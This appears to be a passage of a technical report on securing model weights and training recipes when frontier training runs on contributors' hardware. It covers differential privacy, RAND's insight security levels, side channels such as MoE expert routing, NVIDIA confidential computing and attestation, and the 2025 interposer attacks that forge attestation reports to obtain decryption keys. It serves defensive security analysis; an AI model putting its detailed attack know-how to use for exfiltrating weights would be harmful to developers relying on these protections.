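Noise and batch size evidently work well together. A score of 19 may reflect little more than lucky guesses at common words. To measure how noise affected learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on invented facts and tested it with multiple-choice questions. Accuracy hardly changed until σ exceeded 0.01, ten times the largest value in the attack tests. A developer doing similar fine-tuning could therefore have added more noise than those tests used without losing much accuracy.

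Noise of this sort offers no guarantee against a better attack. Differential privacy does. It limits how much any single example can affect what an observer sees. In the usual form, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, and any set S of possible outcomes of the training procedure M,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A small ε, with a tiny δ (a probability, unrelated to the δᵢ above), means that the observer can hardly tell whether the example was included. To achieve this in training, a developer shrinks any example's gradient that exceeds a fixed length, adds noise in proportion to that length, and tracks the total privacy loss over all the steps. Large batches help because the noise only has to hide one example's contribution, so it is small relative to the sum of many gradients.

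Kalikman and colleagues' accuracy test measured the effect of noise alone in a short fine-tuning job, so it provides little evidence of how much a formal guarantee would harm a model trained on trillions of tokens. Politis and Pappas tested a different defence, blending each activation with a secret decoy from an earlier batch. This cut the share of passages recovered perfectly to 1.5% or less, but the attacker still recovered more than 80% of the tokens. It also raised the model's perplexity by 27% to 32%, which few frontier developers would accept.

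Differential privacy also protects only individual examples. If a fifth of the data is code, removing one file barely changes that share, so the guarantee doesn't hide the mix of data. And it doesn't protect text that the developer gives a contributor in readable form.

### Why a recipe is harder to contain

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* deals with this kind of know-how, which includes architectures and training methods. Weights are one large file, and a developer can keep them in a few places and monitor what leaves. A thief can get a training recipe from code, from internal documents or from the people who wrote it. The recipe may also be very short. Output limits would slow the theft of hundreds of gigabytes of weights, but they would not stop the theft of a learning-rate schedule that fits in an email.

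RAND therefore defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, aimed at the same five classes of attacker as its levels for weights. Each one assumes suitable protection for the weights and adds more. The main tool is compartmentalisation, which means limiting how many people and machines hold each piece of knowledge:

- ISL1 and ISL2 are mostly good general security. At ISL2, only teams that need sensitive research get it.
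- ISL3 brings in formal compartments with lists of authorised people, screening of new staff, and a ban on personal devices for AI research.
- ISL4 requires air-gapped production networks for work that involves the protected insights, and cryptographic separation between compartments.
- ISL5 requires isolated facilities and vetted staff, and nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments.

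Letting a contributor read the recipe is hard to reconcile with this scheme from ISL2 upwards. By ISL3, the contributor's server closely resembles the personal devices that RAND wants to ban, and ISL4 rules out an ordinary training run over the internet. As with the levels for weights, these are benchmarks, not rules that developers must follow.

A developer doesn't have to protect its weights and its training insights equally, however. RAND gives the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. A leaked recipe is of little use to a hobbyist without a data centre, but a rival laboratory could apply it to every later model it trains, and could get it cheaply by joining an open network. The advantage fades over time, though. RAND cites an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months.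 At that rate, a trick that halves the compute needed for training is worth about eight months of general progress.

The developer can design the run to withhold some of the recipe from contributors. In DiLoCo, a central machine can apply the second update rule, so contributors don't need its settings. The developer can also filter the data before sending it out and keep its evaluation results private. If it trains a closed model with a published recipe, contributors learn nothing new about the method.

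### What still leaks when the weights are hidden

If the contributor's hardware or some form of cryptography hides the weights and the text, most of the attacks above become much harder, since they need a copy of at least some layers. But hiding the numbers in a matrix doesn't hide its size, how long the multiplication takes or how much data the machine sends afterwards.

Matrix dimensions alone can reveal a lot about a model's architecture. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, describes an attack called Cache Telepathy, which infers these dimensions by watching calls to the routines that multiply matrices. For the image network ResNet-50, this reduced the number of possible designs from 6 × 10⁴⁶ to 512. *Time Will Tell* (2024) describes earlier work by Wei and colleagues, who inferred layer structure and some training settings from delays on a GPU that they shared with the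 victim. *NVBleed* (2025) shows that activity on the links between GPUs can reveal which of several small models is being trained. The networks in these experiments are old or tiny, and recognising a known design is easier than reconstructing the kind of new design a developer would want to hide.

Traffic volume reveals the size of the model. A Covenant-72B participant uploaded about 2 GB per exchange, and compression made each update about 146 times smaller than it would be in 32-bit numbers. An observer who knew that ratio could multiply the two to get 292 GB, then divide by four bytes per weight to get 73 billion weights. The interval between uploads shows how long each round of training lasts. In a pipeline, the size of each transfer depends on the width of the layers and the number of tokens.

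Finer details are harder to get. *FLARE* (2025) investigates whether network metadata reveals a model's architecture in federated learning, and *FLINT* (2026) tries the same with low-level 5G signals. *FLINT* found that coarse traffic statistics weren't enough to tell modern model families apart, so it used more detailed signals. A developer could hide message sizes by padding every message to a fixed length, but this would use extra bandwidth.

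Contributors who train a mixture-of-experts model may also be able to recover text from the way the model routes tokens. Each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. If the experts sit on different machines, a contributor who sees where a token is sent can tell which experts the model chose, even if the contents are encrypted. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages from these choices alone. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open model that picks four of 32 experts in each of 24 layers. There are 35,960 ways to pick four experts from 32, so the choices carry at most about 15 bits of information per layer, or 363 bits per token. Identifying one token in the model's vocabulary takes less than 18 bits, so the choices can be highly repetitive and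 still identify the token.

The attack needed 100 million tokens of text paired with the model's choices of experts, which an outsider couldn't easily collect for a closed model. It also assumed that the attacker could follow each token separately. Training sends tokens in large batches, so someone watching the network might see only how many went to each machine, though the machine's owner may see more. Nuriyev and Kulp suggest adding dummy work or changing the experts' identities from time to time, but they didn't measure the overhead.

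Contributors can also learn from the client code, the program they install to take part. An ordinary training program specifies the layers, the optimiser and the schedule, so anyone who can read it has much of the training recipe before the run begins. If the developer sends settings only as each round needs them, a copy of the program reveals less, although a patient contributor can still record the settings. The developer can also encrypt the sensitive parts and release the key only to protected hardware. Contributors would then have to let software they can't inspect run on machines connected to their own networks.

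## Confidential computing and attestation on a contributor's GPUs

A developer can encrypt its weights and training program before sending them to a contributor, but the contributor's machine can't train anything until it has the decryption key. Confidential computing aims to get the key to the machine without giving it to the machine's owner. The chips run the developer's program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which the owner's operating system can't read. They also sign a report on the hardware and the software running in the TEE. The developer releases the key only after checking this report, a step called remote attestation.

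Neither part is much use alone. If the chips protected their memory but didn't sign reports, the owner could pass off an ordinary server as one of them and collect the key. If the chips signed reports but left their memory readable, the owner could run the right software and still copy the weights.

### From power-on to the key

NVIDIA's system is the one a contributor is most likely to have. It protects the GPU, and relies on similar features in the host processor, the server's main chip, which comes from Intel or AMD. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe the procedure, which goes roughly like this:

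1. The owner turns on memory protection in the server's start-up settings. Intel calls its version TDX and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP. The owner also switches the GPU into confidential mode.
2. The GPU restarts and loads only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. It closes its debugging port and turns off the counters that engineers use to study a program's performance.
3. The server starts a confidential virtual machine. An ordinary virtual machine is a simulated computer whose contents the host can read. Here the host processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the owner's software can't reach.
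4. The GPU's driver, running inside the virtual machine, agrees on a secret session key with the GPU. From then on they encrypt everything they send each other.
5. The host processor and the GPU each sign a report on their identity, firmware and settings.
6. The model's owner, or a service it trusts, checks both reports.
7. A server called a key broker sends the decryption key into the virtual machine, which unlocks the weights and passes them to the GPU over the encrypted link.

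Step 4 uses a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret over a line that somebody else is recording. In its textbook form, both sides know a large prime p and a number g. The driver picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ mod p, while the GPU picks b and sends gᵇ mod p. Each side then raises what it received to the power of its own secret, and both arrive at the same key:

(gᵇ)ᵃ = (gᵃ)ᵇ = gᵃᵇ (mod p)

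An eavesdropper sees gᵃ and gᵇ but has no practical way to compute gᵃᵇ. An owner who controls the connection could still impersonate the GPU, so the driver must also verify the GPU's identity. NVIDIA builds an identity key into each chip for this purpose.

The report on the software relies on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes completely if anyone alters the file. As the virtual machine starts, the processor adds each component, such as the firmware and the core of the operating system, to a running fingerprint:

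new fingerprint = hash(old fingerprint, next component)

The developer computes the expected fingerprint from its own copies of the components. If the owner has changed a component or loaded them in a different order, the fingerprints won't match and the key is not released. The developer can also ask for the report to include a fresh random number, which stops the owner from replaying an old report.

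The developer has to trust the chip makers instead of the contributor. Anyone who obtained the chip makers' root signing keys could forge attestation reports for an unprotected machine.

### What stays readable

The owner can normally attach a device to the PCIe bus, which connects the host processor to the GPU, and record the data that passes. In confidential mode, that device records only encrypted data. The GPU can't read the virtual machine's protected memory directly, so the two exchange encrypted data through an area of ordinary memory called a bounce buffer. The owner can read the buffer but can't decrypt its contents. Blackwell GPUs, the generation after Hopper, can instead encrypt traffic on the bus itself if the host processor supports this, which avoids copying the data through the buffer.

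The weights are still unencrypted in the GPU's computing circuits, and a Hopper-generation H100 also keeps them unencrypted in its main memory. The H100's memory chips are in the same package as the processor, so an owner can't simply clip a probe onto the connection between them. On the RTX Pro 6000, a workstation and server card, the memory chips are separate components on the board. The server edition encrypts data moving between the processor and these chips, according to NVIDIA's release notes (2025).

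In a server with eight GPUs, the GPUs also exchange data over fast links called NVLink. Hopper's eight-GPU mode leaves this traffic unencrypted because NVIDIA removed the encryption to improve performance. Depending on how the developer divides the work within the server, the traffic may include activations or weights.

A developer could avoid these links by using one GPU at a time, but only for a small model. Training with AdamW requires storing three numbers per weight, which take up six bytes if each number is stored in two bytes. An 80 GB H100 could hold this training state for at most 13 billion weights, with no room left for activations or gradients. A model the size of Covenant-72B would need at least 432 GB, so a contributor training a full copy needs several GPUs working closely together.

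Blackwell encrypts NVLink with dedicated circuits, which avoids most of the slowdown. The white paper of August 2025 describes this feature, but according to NVIDIA's release notes from the same month, each virtual machine could use only one B200 (a Blackwell data-centre GPU). In an NVIDIA forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user later confirmed that eight B200s were working together with full encryption on a newer driver.

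Long runs are also difficult because the encryption weakens if the chips use one key for too long. According to NVIDIA's 2025 notes, neither Hopper's eight-GPU mode nor the single-GPU Blackwell mode could replace its keys while running. For the Hopper mode, NVIDIA advises restarting the virtual machine to get new ones. Each restart during a run of several weeks would require repeating attestation and reloading the model, although a network built to tolerate contributors dropping out could probably cope.

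### Which machines qualify

The table covers NVIDIA hardware. HGX is the company's design for a server board that carries several linked GPUs.

| Hardware | Confidential mode | Links between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 (Hopper) | one GPU, or eight in an air-cooled HGX server | readable in the eight-GPU mode |
| B200, B300 (Blackwell) | up to eight GPUs | encrypted |
| RTX Pro 6000 Server Edition (Blackwell) | one GPU | not used |
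| Vera Rubin NVL72 | a rack of 72 GPUs | encrypted |
| DGX Spark, a small desktop machine | none | not applicable |

Rubin is the newest of these generations. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* names 11 cloud companies that are adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave. The NVL72 rack encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 host processors, according to VentureBeat, but such a rack suits a cloud company much better than a volunteer.

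Neither NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, which lists the hardware for one of its confidential software packages, nor the company's deployment tables include consumer GeForce cards. The DGX Spark has a Blackwell chip, but a reply in the forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10* says it doesn't support confidential computing. Most of Pluralis-8B's contributors therefore couldn't have taken part in a network that required attestation. Covenant-72B's participants, with eight B200s each, had suitable GPUs, though their servers might not have qualified in other respects.

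Google's TPUs and other companies' accelerators need their own protections, since NVIDIA's don't extend to them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a workaround that attaches accelerators without a TEE to the host processor's TEE. The accelerator itself still can't encrypt its memory or prove its identity, so this approach is better suited to a cloud company's controlled data centre than to a contributor's home. Few contributors are likely to own TPUs, because Google has mostly kept them in data centres that it runs or contracts.

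A supported GPU also needs the right server around it. Nertney (2026), in *Deployment Guide for Confidential Computing*, gives the requirements:

- **Host processor.** Intel's Emerald Rapids or Granite Rapids, or AMD's Milan, Genoa or Turin. Many H100 servers contain an older Intel generation, Sapphire Rapids, which isn't on the list.
- **Firmware.** A recent version for the GPU and for the processor's own security features. On AMD, for example, SEV-SNP won't start if the firmware is older than version 1.51.
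- **Settings.** The owner must enable memory encryption and TDX or SEV-SNP in the BIOS, the server's start-up settings. The guide also recommends a motherboard that supports Secure Boot, which checks signatures on the operating system.
- **Operating system.** For Blackwell, Ubuntu 25.10 on the host and Ubuntu 24.04 inside the virtual machine. Servers with several Blackwell GPUs also need a program called Fabric Manager to run the links between them.

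This work is routine for a small hosting company but demanding for a hobbyist. The owner may also have to commit the whole server. In the set-up that *Supported Platforms* covers, every GPU must be in confidential mode and belong to the same virtual machine, so the owner couldn't lend six GPUs and keep two for other work.

### Closed models on other people's machines

Companies already use this technology to run closed models on hardware they don't hold. According to NVIDIA's product page, Dell and the AI developer SpaceXAI use it on Blackwell GPUs to protect proprietary weights on customers' premises. In an NVIDIA reference design for such installations, the model's provider keeps the keys and releases them only after attestation. These installations resemble a contributor's machine in that the customer owns the server and the building. But a business customer has signed a contract and has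 a reputation to lose, and the server only runs a finished model rather than training one.

In October 2026 NVIDIA added Confidential Bare Metal, an option for frontier developers. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that it lets them run sensitive work on dedicated servers belonging to clouds and other companies. "Bare metal" means that the developer also controls the host operating system, instead of renting a virtual machine that runs on someone else's. NVIDIA's documentation places the server's owner outside the trusted part of the system, but the developer's own administrators and host software inside it. The developer therefore has more software to secure, and an attacker who compromised one of those administrators would already have trusted access. The option suits a provider that can hand over entire servers, but it would be awkward for someone who lends a machine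 overnight.

Manifold Labs, which runs an open compute network called Targon, has gone furthest towards using strangers' machines. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper with Intel, describes a network whose providers are anonymous and unvetted. A provider with suitable hardware asks Targon for a virtual machine. Targon makes a fresh copy, encrypts its disk with a new random key, and records the fingerprint that the copy should produce when it starts. The provider can download and store the copy but can't open it.

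When the virtual machine starts, a small program inside it requests a signed report from the processor and sends it to Targon's key broker, which has Intel's verification service check it. If the fingerprint matches, the broker releases the disk key in a form that only that virtual machine can use. The machine must be verified again about every 72 minutes. For these later checks, it first collects a signed report from the GPUs and places it inside the processor's report, so that one signature covers both and a provider can't combine reports from two different servers. A machine that fails gets no more work. This limits the damage but doesn't recover weights the provider has already copied.

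The broker also ties each virtual machine to the internet address from which it first passed the check. If the address changes, the virtual machine becomes permanently unusable and the provider has to request another. This makes it harder to move a copy elsewhere, but an internet address doesn't prove who has physical custody of the server.

Targon operates the key broker, so a developer with a closed model would be trusting Manifold as well as the chip makers unless it ran its own broker. The virtual machines start their GPUs in Protected PCIe mode, NVIDIA's name for the eight-GPU Hopper mode. On those servers, the traffic between GPUs crosses an anonymous owner's circuit board unencrypted. Targon now also has instructions for servers with several Blackwell GPUs, where that traffic would be encrypted.

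Patidar and colleagues say the platform rents out GPUs and runs inference, among other jobs. They present it as suitable for large-scale training but report no training run.

The start-up Workshop Labs fine-tunes frontier open-source models on its customers' private data inside a TEE, according to Tinfoil (2026), the company that provides the TEE service. The data enters in encrypted form, jobs use several GPUs, and the resulting weights never leave the protected area. Workshop Labs designed the system so that even its own staff can't see the data. This shows that real training work is possible under these restrictions, and that it can produce weights that nobody ever holds in readable form. However, the starting models were public, and fine-tuning usually takes a tiny fraction of the compute that pretraining does.

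Nobody appears to have published a full pretraining run of a large language model inside TEEs, whether on their own machines or on other people's. The closest offering is continued pretraining, in which a developer trains an existing model further on new text. Phala's *Private Training* advertises this on groups of H200 servers that exchange encrypted gradients. Its one example is a rare-disease genomics model with 54,000 samples, which is very small for pretraining.

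### What pretraining would require

Conventional pretraining fits poorly with confidential mode. In a large data centre, network cards usually read GPU memory directly so gradients can move between servers at full speed. NVIDIA lists this feature, GPUDirect RDMA, as incompatible with its Hopper and Blackwell confidential modes in the 2025 release, so data bound for another server must first pass through the host processor's protected memory.

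Routing data through the host processor would barely slow low-communication training, because moving one of Covenant-72B's 2 GB updates this way takes very little time compared with sending it over the internet. Confidential computing may therefore suit training over the internet better than training in a data centre.

The updates also need protection, which RAND's conditions for confidential computing don't cover. The TEEs could check one another's attestation reports, agree on keys, and encrypt every update they exchange. Targon already joins its virtual machines in an encrypted private network. The machine that averages the updates would have to be a TEE too, or belong to the developer. Contributors could then learn the size and timing of the encrypted updates but not their contents.

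Attestation would also help prevent sabotage, which Covenant-72B's organisers had to catch by testing updates. If every contributor had to prove it was running the developer's program, none could fake the work by changing the program. The developer would still want some tests, in case someone broke the protection.

### Leaving out the host processor

NVIDIA's usual design needs two trusted execution environments (TEEs), one on the host processor and one on the GPU. The weights pass through both, so a flaw in either can expose them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an alternative in which only the accelerator has the key. The host processor passes along encrypted data that it can't read, so no program on it needs protection. A contributor could use an older server, and a successful attack on Intel's or AMD's protections would not expose the weights.

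Researchers from Microsoft and Graphcore, a British chip company, built experimental support for confidential computing into Graphcore's GC200 processor and described the design, IPU Trusted Extensions (ITX), in 2022. The chip has its own root of trust, which signs attestation reports, and encryption engines that decrypt code and data as they arrive. Several parties can each supply encrypted data for a joint training job without relying on a trusted execution environment in the host. The team tested the design by training standard neural networks on a development board.

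The GC200 keeps its working data in about 900 MB of on-chip memory, which leaves an attacker little to probe but makes large models awkward to handle. At two bytes per weight, a 72B model takes up 144 GB, so its weights alone would fill 160 such chips. A developer could store most of the model in encrypted memory outside the chip, but would then have to move parts of it on and off the chip constantly.

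Ascend-CC, which researchers at Huawei proposed in 2024, applies a similar idea to the company's Ascend accelerators. The host gives up control of the accelerator's memory during a job and can't read it until the job ends. The design also encrypts the small programs for each operation and attests to each task, so the host can't substitute a different calculation without detection. The researchers tested Ascend-CC on Llama 2 and Llama 3. It is better evidence about running models on such hardware than about training them.

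Contributors cannot yet use either design in place of NVIDIA's system, because ITX was experimental and Ascend-CC is a research proposal. Both show that the second TEE is the manufacturer's choice, and that later chips could work without it.

### The conditions for SL4 and SL5

Targon's design doesn't meet RAND's SL4 rule that the key must originate inside the TEE, because Targon creates the key outside and sends it in. A pretraining run could come closer to meeting the rule than a service that runs finished models, because a TEE could generate the random starting weights itself. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that developers of dangerous models may want to isolate the weights from the beginning of pretraining, so that even the developers can't read them directly. In a distributed run, though, many TEEs need the same weights, so they would have to share keys or re-encrypt the weights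 for each other. It is unclear whether RAND's rule would allow either.

Attestation is well suited to enforcing SL4's rule about audited and signed code, but it slows ordinary research. Developers often change the training program during a run, for instance when the loss suddenly rises. Every change to the attested code produces a new fingerprint, which the developer has to approve before any machine can get the key again. Engineers also lose the performance counters they normally use to find out why a job is slow. NVIDIA has a development mode that restores the counters, but a GPU in that mode fails attestation, so engineers would have to do this work on the developer's own machines.

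The remaining condition is resistance to physical attack, which better software can't provide. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that NVIDIA's protections cover "basic physical attacks", such as recording the traffic on a bus, but not sophisticated ones. Thiergart and colleagues found that AI chip makers generally exclude sophisticated attacks too. Targon's threat model assumes that the attacker has full physical control of the server but that Intel's and NVIDIA's protections still hold.

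## Whether the protection holds when the attacker owns the machine

Targon's design relies on confidential virtual machines to withstand an attacker with physical access to the server, which Intel and AMD don't guarantee. The two companies built the technology for cloud data centres, where the host's software might be hostile but guards and locked doors keep most people away from the hardware. A contributor can keep the server anywhere and open it at any time.

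### What the chip makers exclude

Some physical attacks fail. A thief who removes the memory modules and reads them in another machine finds only encrypted data. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) calls such attacks passive. Active attacks interfere with a machine while it runs, for example through a device placed between the processor and its memory. Intel and AMD both exclude active attacks from the protection their products offer.

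Intel (2026) describes the limits of memory protection in a technical paper. The table gives Intel's ratings against attackers with physical access. The integrity mode, a newer option, also checks whether anyone has altered the data.

| What the attacker tries to do | Standard mode | Integrity mode |
|---|---|---|
| read protected memory | partial protection | partial protection |
| alter it | none | partial protection |
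| put back an old copy of it | none | none |

"Partial" protection against reading means that the encryption hides data from someone who sees the encrypted version once, but not from someone who watches it change, which a contributor to a training run could do for weeks.

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that this technology is supposed to protect against physical access. Intel can answer that it published the limits in 2021. But many applications use TEEs so that nobody has to trust the machine's operator, and an attestation report looks the same whether or not the server is physically guarded.

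### Why encrypted memory leaks

The processor encrypts memory in blocks of 16 bytes. Write P for the contents of a block, a for its address and K for the secret key. The encrypted block is then

C = E(K, a, P)

The ciphertext depends only on the data, its address and the key, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. If a location only ever holds "yes" or "no", someone recording the traffic sees two ciphertexts there. Once they learn which is which, they can read every later answer without breaking the encryption. Intel describes this as building a dictionary.

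Cryptographic keys are vulnerable because the values a processor handles while using a key depend on that key. Weights are harder to read this way because a block holds eight two-byte weights, which have far too many possible combinations to list. But an attacker who has the key that signs attestation reports can get the developer to send the weights and the means to decrypt them, without having to read the weights from memory.

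Intel's older consumer chips encrypted memory using a value that changed at every write, so the same data looked different each time. Intel dropped this from its server chips so that they could protect about a terabyte of memory instead of 512 MB. Programmers can restore some of the protection by adding fresh random values to their data at every write, which takes extra storage. A developer could do this in its own training program, but only Intel could do it in the code that signs Intel's reports.

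### The attacks of 2025

In September and October 2025, two academic groups published three attacks that exploit these limits. All three use an interposer, a device placed between the processor and a memory module. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory. SGX is an older Intel technology that protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine.

| Attack | Memory | Protection broken | Equipment | What the attacker gains |
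|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | under $1,000 | a key for signing false reports |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | about $50 | access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | under $1,000 | a key for signing false Intel reports; secret keys from AMD virtual machines |

The WireTap team tried its stolen key on four blockchain networks that rely on SGX. Extracting the key took less than 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, a company building such a network. On the test version of one network, Secret, the team used a false report to join and receive the secret seed that the nodes share.

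Battering RAM gets past a check that the server makes when it starts. The device behaves normally at first, then redirects protected addresses to places the attacker controls, according to the researchers' website (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). Intel (2025) says this lets an attacker read and change memory that SGX protects.

TEE.fail matters most for training because it works on current servers. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors and the Xeon 6 as affected. These include both Intel generations that NVIDIA accepts as hosts for confidential GPUs.

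*Poster: TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes extracting the signing key from an Intel machine that had every security update. Intel's TDX relies on SGX to sign its reports, so the stolen key worked for both. The team could use it to sign any report, and Intel's verification gave the signed reports its highest status, "UpToDate". The Ritual essay mentions a false report that passed even though its software fingerprints were nonsense.

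Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's check without breaking its GPU. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* explains that NVIDIA's system relies on a genuine confidential virtual machine to show that the host can be trusted. Once the team could fake the virtual machine, they presented a GPU report from a different computer as their own. This let them pass the check while running applications, including a front end for a language model, with no hardware protection. Targon's single signature over both reports wouldn't prevent this, because someone who can forge that signature can put any GPU report under it.

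AMD's newest server processors can hide encrypted memory from the host's software, but a device on the memory connection can still capture the traffic. Researchers used such a device to extract signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine.

Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues used second-hand parts and say that hobbyists could do the same. SecurityWeek reports that they also published the interposer's schematics. The attack requires control of the server's operating system, which a contributor already has. Estimates of how long it takes range from three minutes, in a news report that Schneier quotes, to about 15 minutes, in the Ritual essay.

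The equipment fits RAND's budget for an SL1 attacker, though most amateurs would struggle to use it. An SL2 attacker, a capable individual working alone, could plausibly repeat the published work if they owned the server. The current combination of host processor and GPU almost certainly fails against a contributor with an SL3 attacker's resources. The premise that hardware protection fails against someone who holds the machine is therefore true even for attackers well below SL5.

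### Why one false report is enough

A false report contains the right fingerprint and has a valid signature, so the developer's key broker releases the key to an ordinary server, whose owner can then decrypt the weights and copy them. If the developer notices later, it can refuse to send that machine any more keys, but it can't recall the copy.

Sabotage is easier to recover from, because a developer that finds corrupted updates can go back to an earlier checkpoint. More contributors can even help, since one honest machine may reveal another's false result. The Ritual essay points out that secrecy works the other way: each operator that holds the secret is another place where it can escape. If each of n contributors independently has a probability q of being a capable thief, the chance that at least one is a thief is

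1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With 70 contributors, as in Covenant-72B, and a 1% chance for each, the formula gives about 50%. A thief could also join near the end of the run, when the weights are most valuable, and pass the check just once.

Pipeline parallelism offers some protection, because one false report would give an owner only one stage of the model. Intel's certificate ties a stolen key to the chip it came from, so a developer could admit each chip only once and reject reports for invented machines signed with the same key. The owner would then need more chips to get more stages.

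Protecting the signing key wouldn't be enough. In a separate test on Secret, Chuang and colleagues took a private key directly from a node's protected memory and used it to obtain the network's master key. All the nodes shared this key, so one node was enough to expose the whole network's data. A training network whose machines share one key for the weights would have the same weakness.

### No repair for existing chips

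Intel says its memory encryption isn't meant to stop these attacks, and it decided not to list WireTap and Battering RAM as vulnerabilities in the public CVE catalogue. AMD plans no mitigations for the same reason, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Chip makers often fix flaws by updating microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor, but according to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that such updates can't change the memory encryption engine of current processors.

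Intel's integrity mode, available on the fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM that redirect addresses, but it doesn't stop an attacker from recognising repeated ciphertexts. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, writes that waiting for robust hardware fixes is "not realistic as of 2026".

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a newer attack that needs no interposer. It uses only software to extract the secret seed used to derive the attestation key of AMD's Milan processors. The attack combines a flaw that lets the attacker run code on the chip's security processor with another that exposes the stored seed. NVIDIA accepts Milan as a host for confidential GPUs. A locked room wouldn't prevent this attack, so a developer would also have to exclude the affected chips.

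The attacks in 2025 all targeted memory attached to the host processor. The designs from Graphcore and Huawei do not rely on the host for security, so they would prevent these attacks. A developer could encrypt the weights for one specific accelerator, so that a thief could not decrypt them using an attestation report from another. The accelerator would still have to resist physical attacks by its owner, and NVIDIA claims protection against only basic ones.

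### Proving who holds the machine

An attacker needs physical access to a server to use an interposer, so a developer might send keys only to machines that come with a custody proof. Ordinary attestation doesn't supply one. When the Ritual essay appeared, Google had published the firmware for its confidential virtual machines but did not sign anything that tied an Intel report to its own buildings. Anyone with a suitable server could start the same firmware at home and produce a report that looked like one from Google.

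**Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE)** adds the missing signature. Each Intel server has an identifier that appears in its attestation reports. The organisation that owns the server signs a statement linking that identifier to its own name, and the developer checks that the identifier in the statement matches the one in the report. The statement proves that the signer vouches for the machine, but it doesn't verify the machine's location. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) says that the statement is only as trustworthy as its signer.

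Intel has released open-source tools for creating and checking these statements. According to *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post by the Intel moderator Benny_Intel, the first version of one tool only extracted identifiers. By July 2026, Bronk and colleagues had described a tool that could also sign the statements. But hosting companies don't necessarily use these tools. When the Ritual essay appeared, mid-sized companies such as OVH and OpenMetal offered suitable Intel servers but no custody statement.

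A statement lasts five years by default, though Bronk and colleagues advise shorter periods. The format has no way to revoke a single statement early. If a server changes hands, its operator should reset it, which creates a new identifier and makes the old statement useless, but a dishonest operator can skip the reset. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, warn that a colluding operator could remove an endorsed machine from the data centre and still pass the check from elsewhere.

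**Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA)** uses a second security chip, the trusted platform module (TPM) found on many server boards. Rezabek and colleagues designed the version for a server whose host software is also untrusted to work roughly as follows:

1. As the server starts, the TPM records fingerprints of the host software.
2. The TPM creates a signing key that works only if those fingerprints are the approved ones.
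3. The confidential virtual machine includes a fingerprint of the TPM's key in its own attestation report.
4. The developer asks for fresh reports from both and checks that they match.
5. A certificate from the data-centre company shows that the TPM belongs to it.

This proves more than POE because it also covers the hypervisor, the host program that runs virtual machines. That matters because some attacks extract secrets by manipulating the hypervisor without touching the hardware. Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Google Cloud with Intel processors, but AMD's current reports lack some of the measurements the design needs. *Mind the Gap*, from Flashbots, where much of the work took place, adds that many cloud providers don't offer the necessary TPM access and may be reluctant to offer it.

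The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a registry that links chips to the providers that hold them, without relying on the provider's own signature. At the time of the Ritual essay, people inspected the hardware in person, and the planned automatic and continuous checks weren't in use. An inspection shows who had the server that day. This is weak evidence for a server in a contributor's home, because the owner can open it after the inspector leaves.

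Sakurai's proposal, TEE Anchor, lets any organisation sign certificates for its chips and withdraw them later. It covers Intel, AMD and Arm processors, and the open-source prototype adds about five milliseconds to each check on Intel hardware. TPM reports take 300 to 550 milliseconds, but neither delay would matter to a training network that checks its machines about once an hour. Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers who have physical access to the endorsing organisation's machines.

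That exclusion matters because a thief may need only a few minutes with an endorsed server to steal a key that carries its approved identity. With POE or TEE Anchor, reports signed with that key on another machine should pass until the endorsement expires or somebody invalidates it. This could happen even if the custody proof had identified the right chip, because the thief would no longer need to be near it.

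### Approved chips and sealed machines

A list of approved chips is simpler. The developer records the identity of each processor it trusts and refuses keys to all others. Chuang and colleagues suggest limiting such a list to processors in physically secure locations, and several blockchain networks have adopted lists or were introducing them. Checking a report against the list proves that it carries an approved chip's identity, but can't detect whether someone has moved the chip or stolen its key since the chip was listed, so the developer must trust whoever looks after it.

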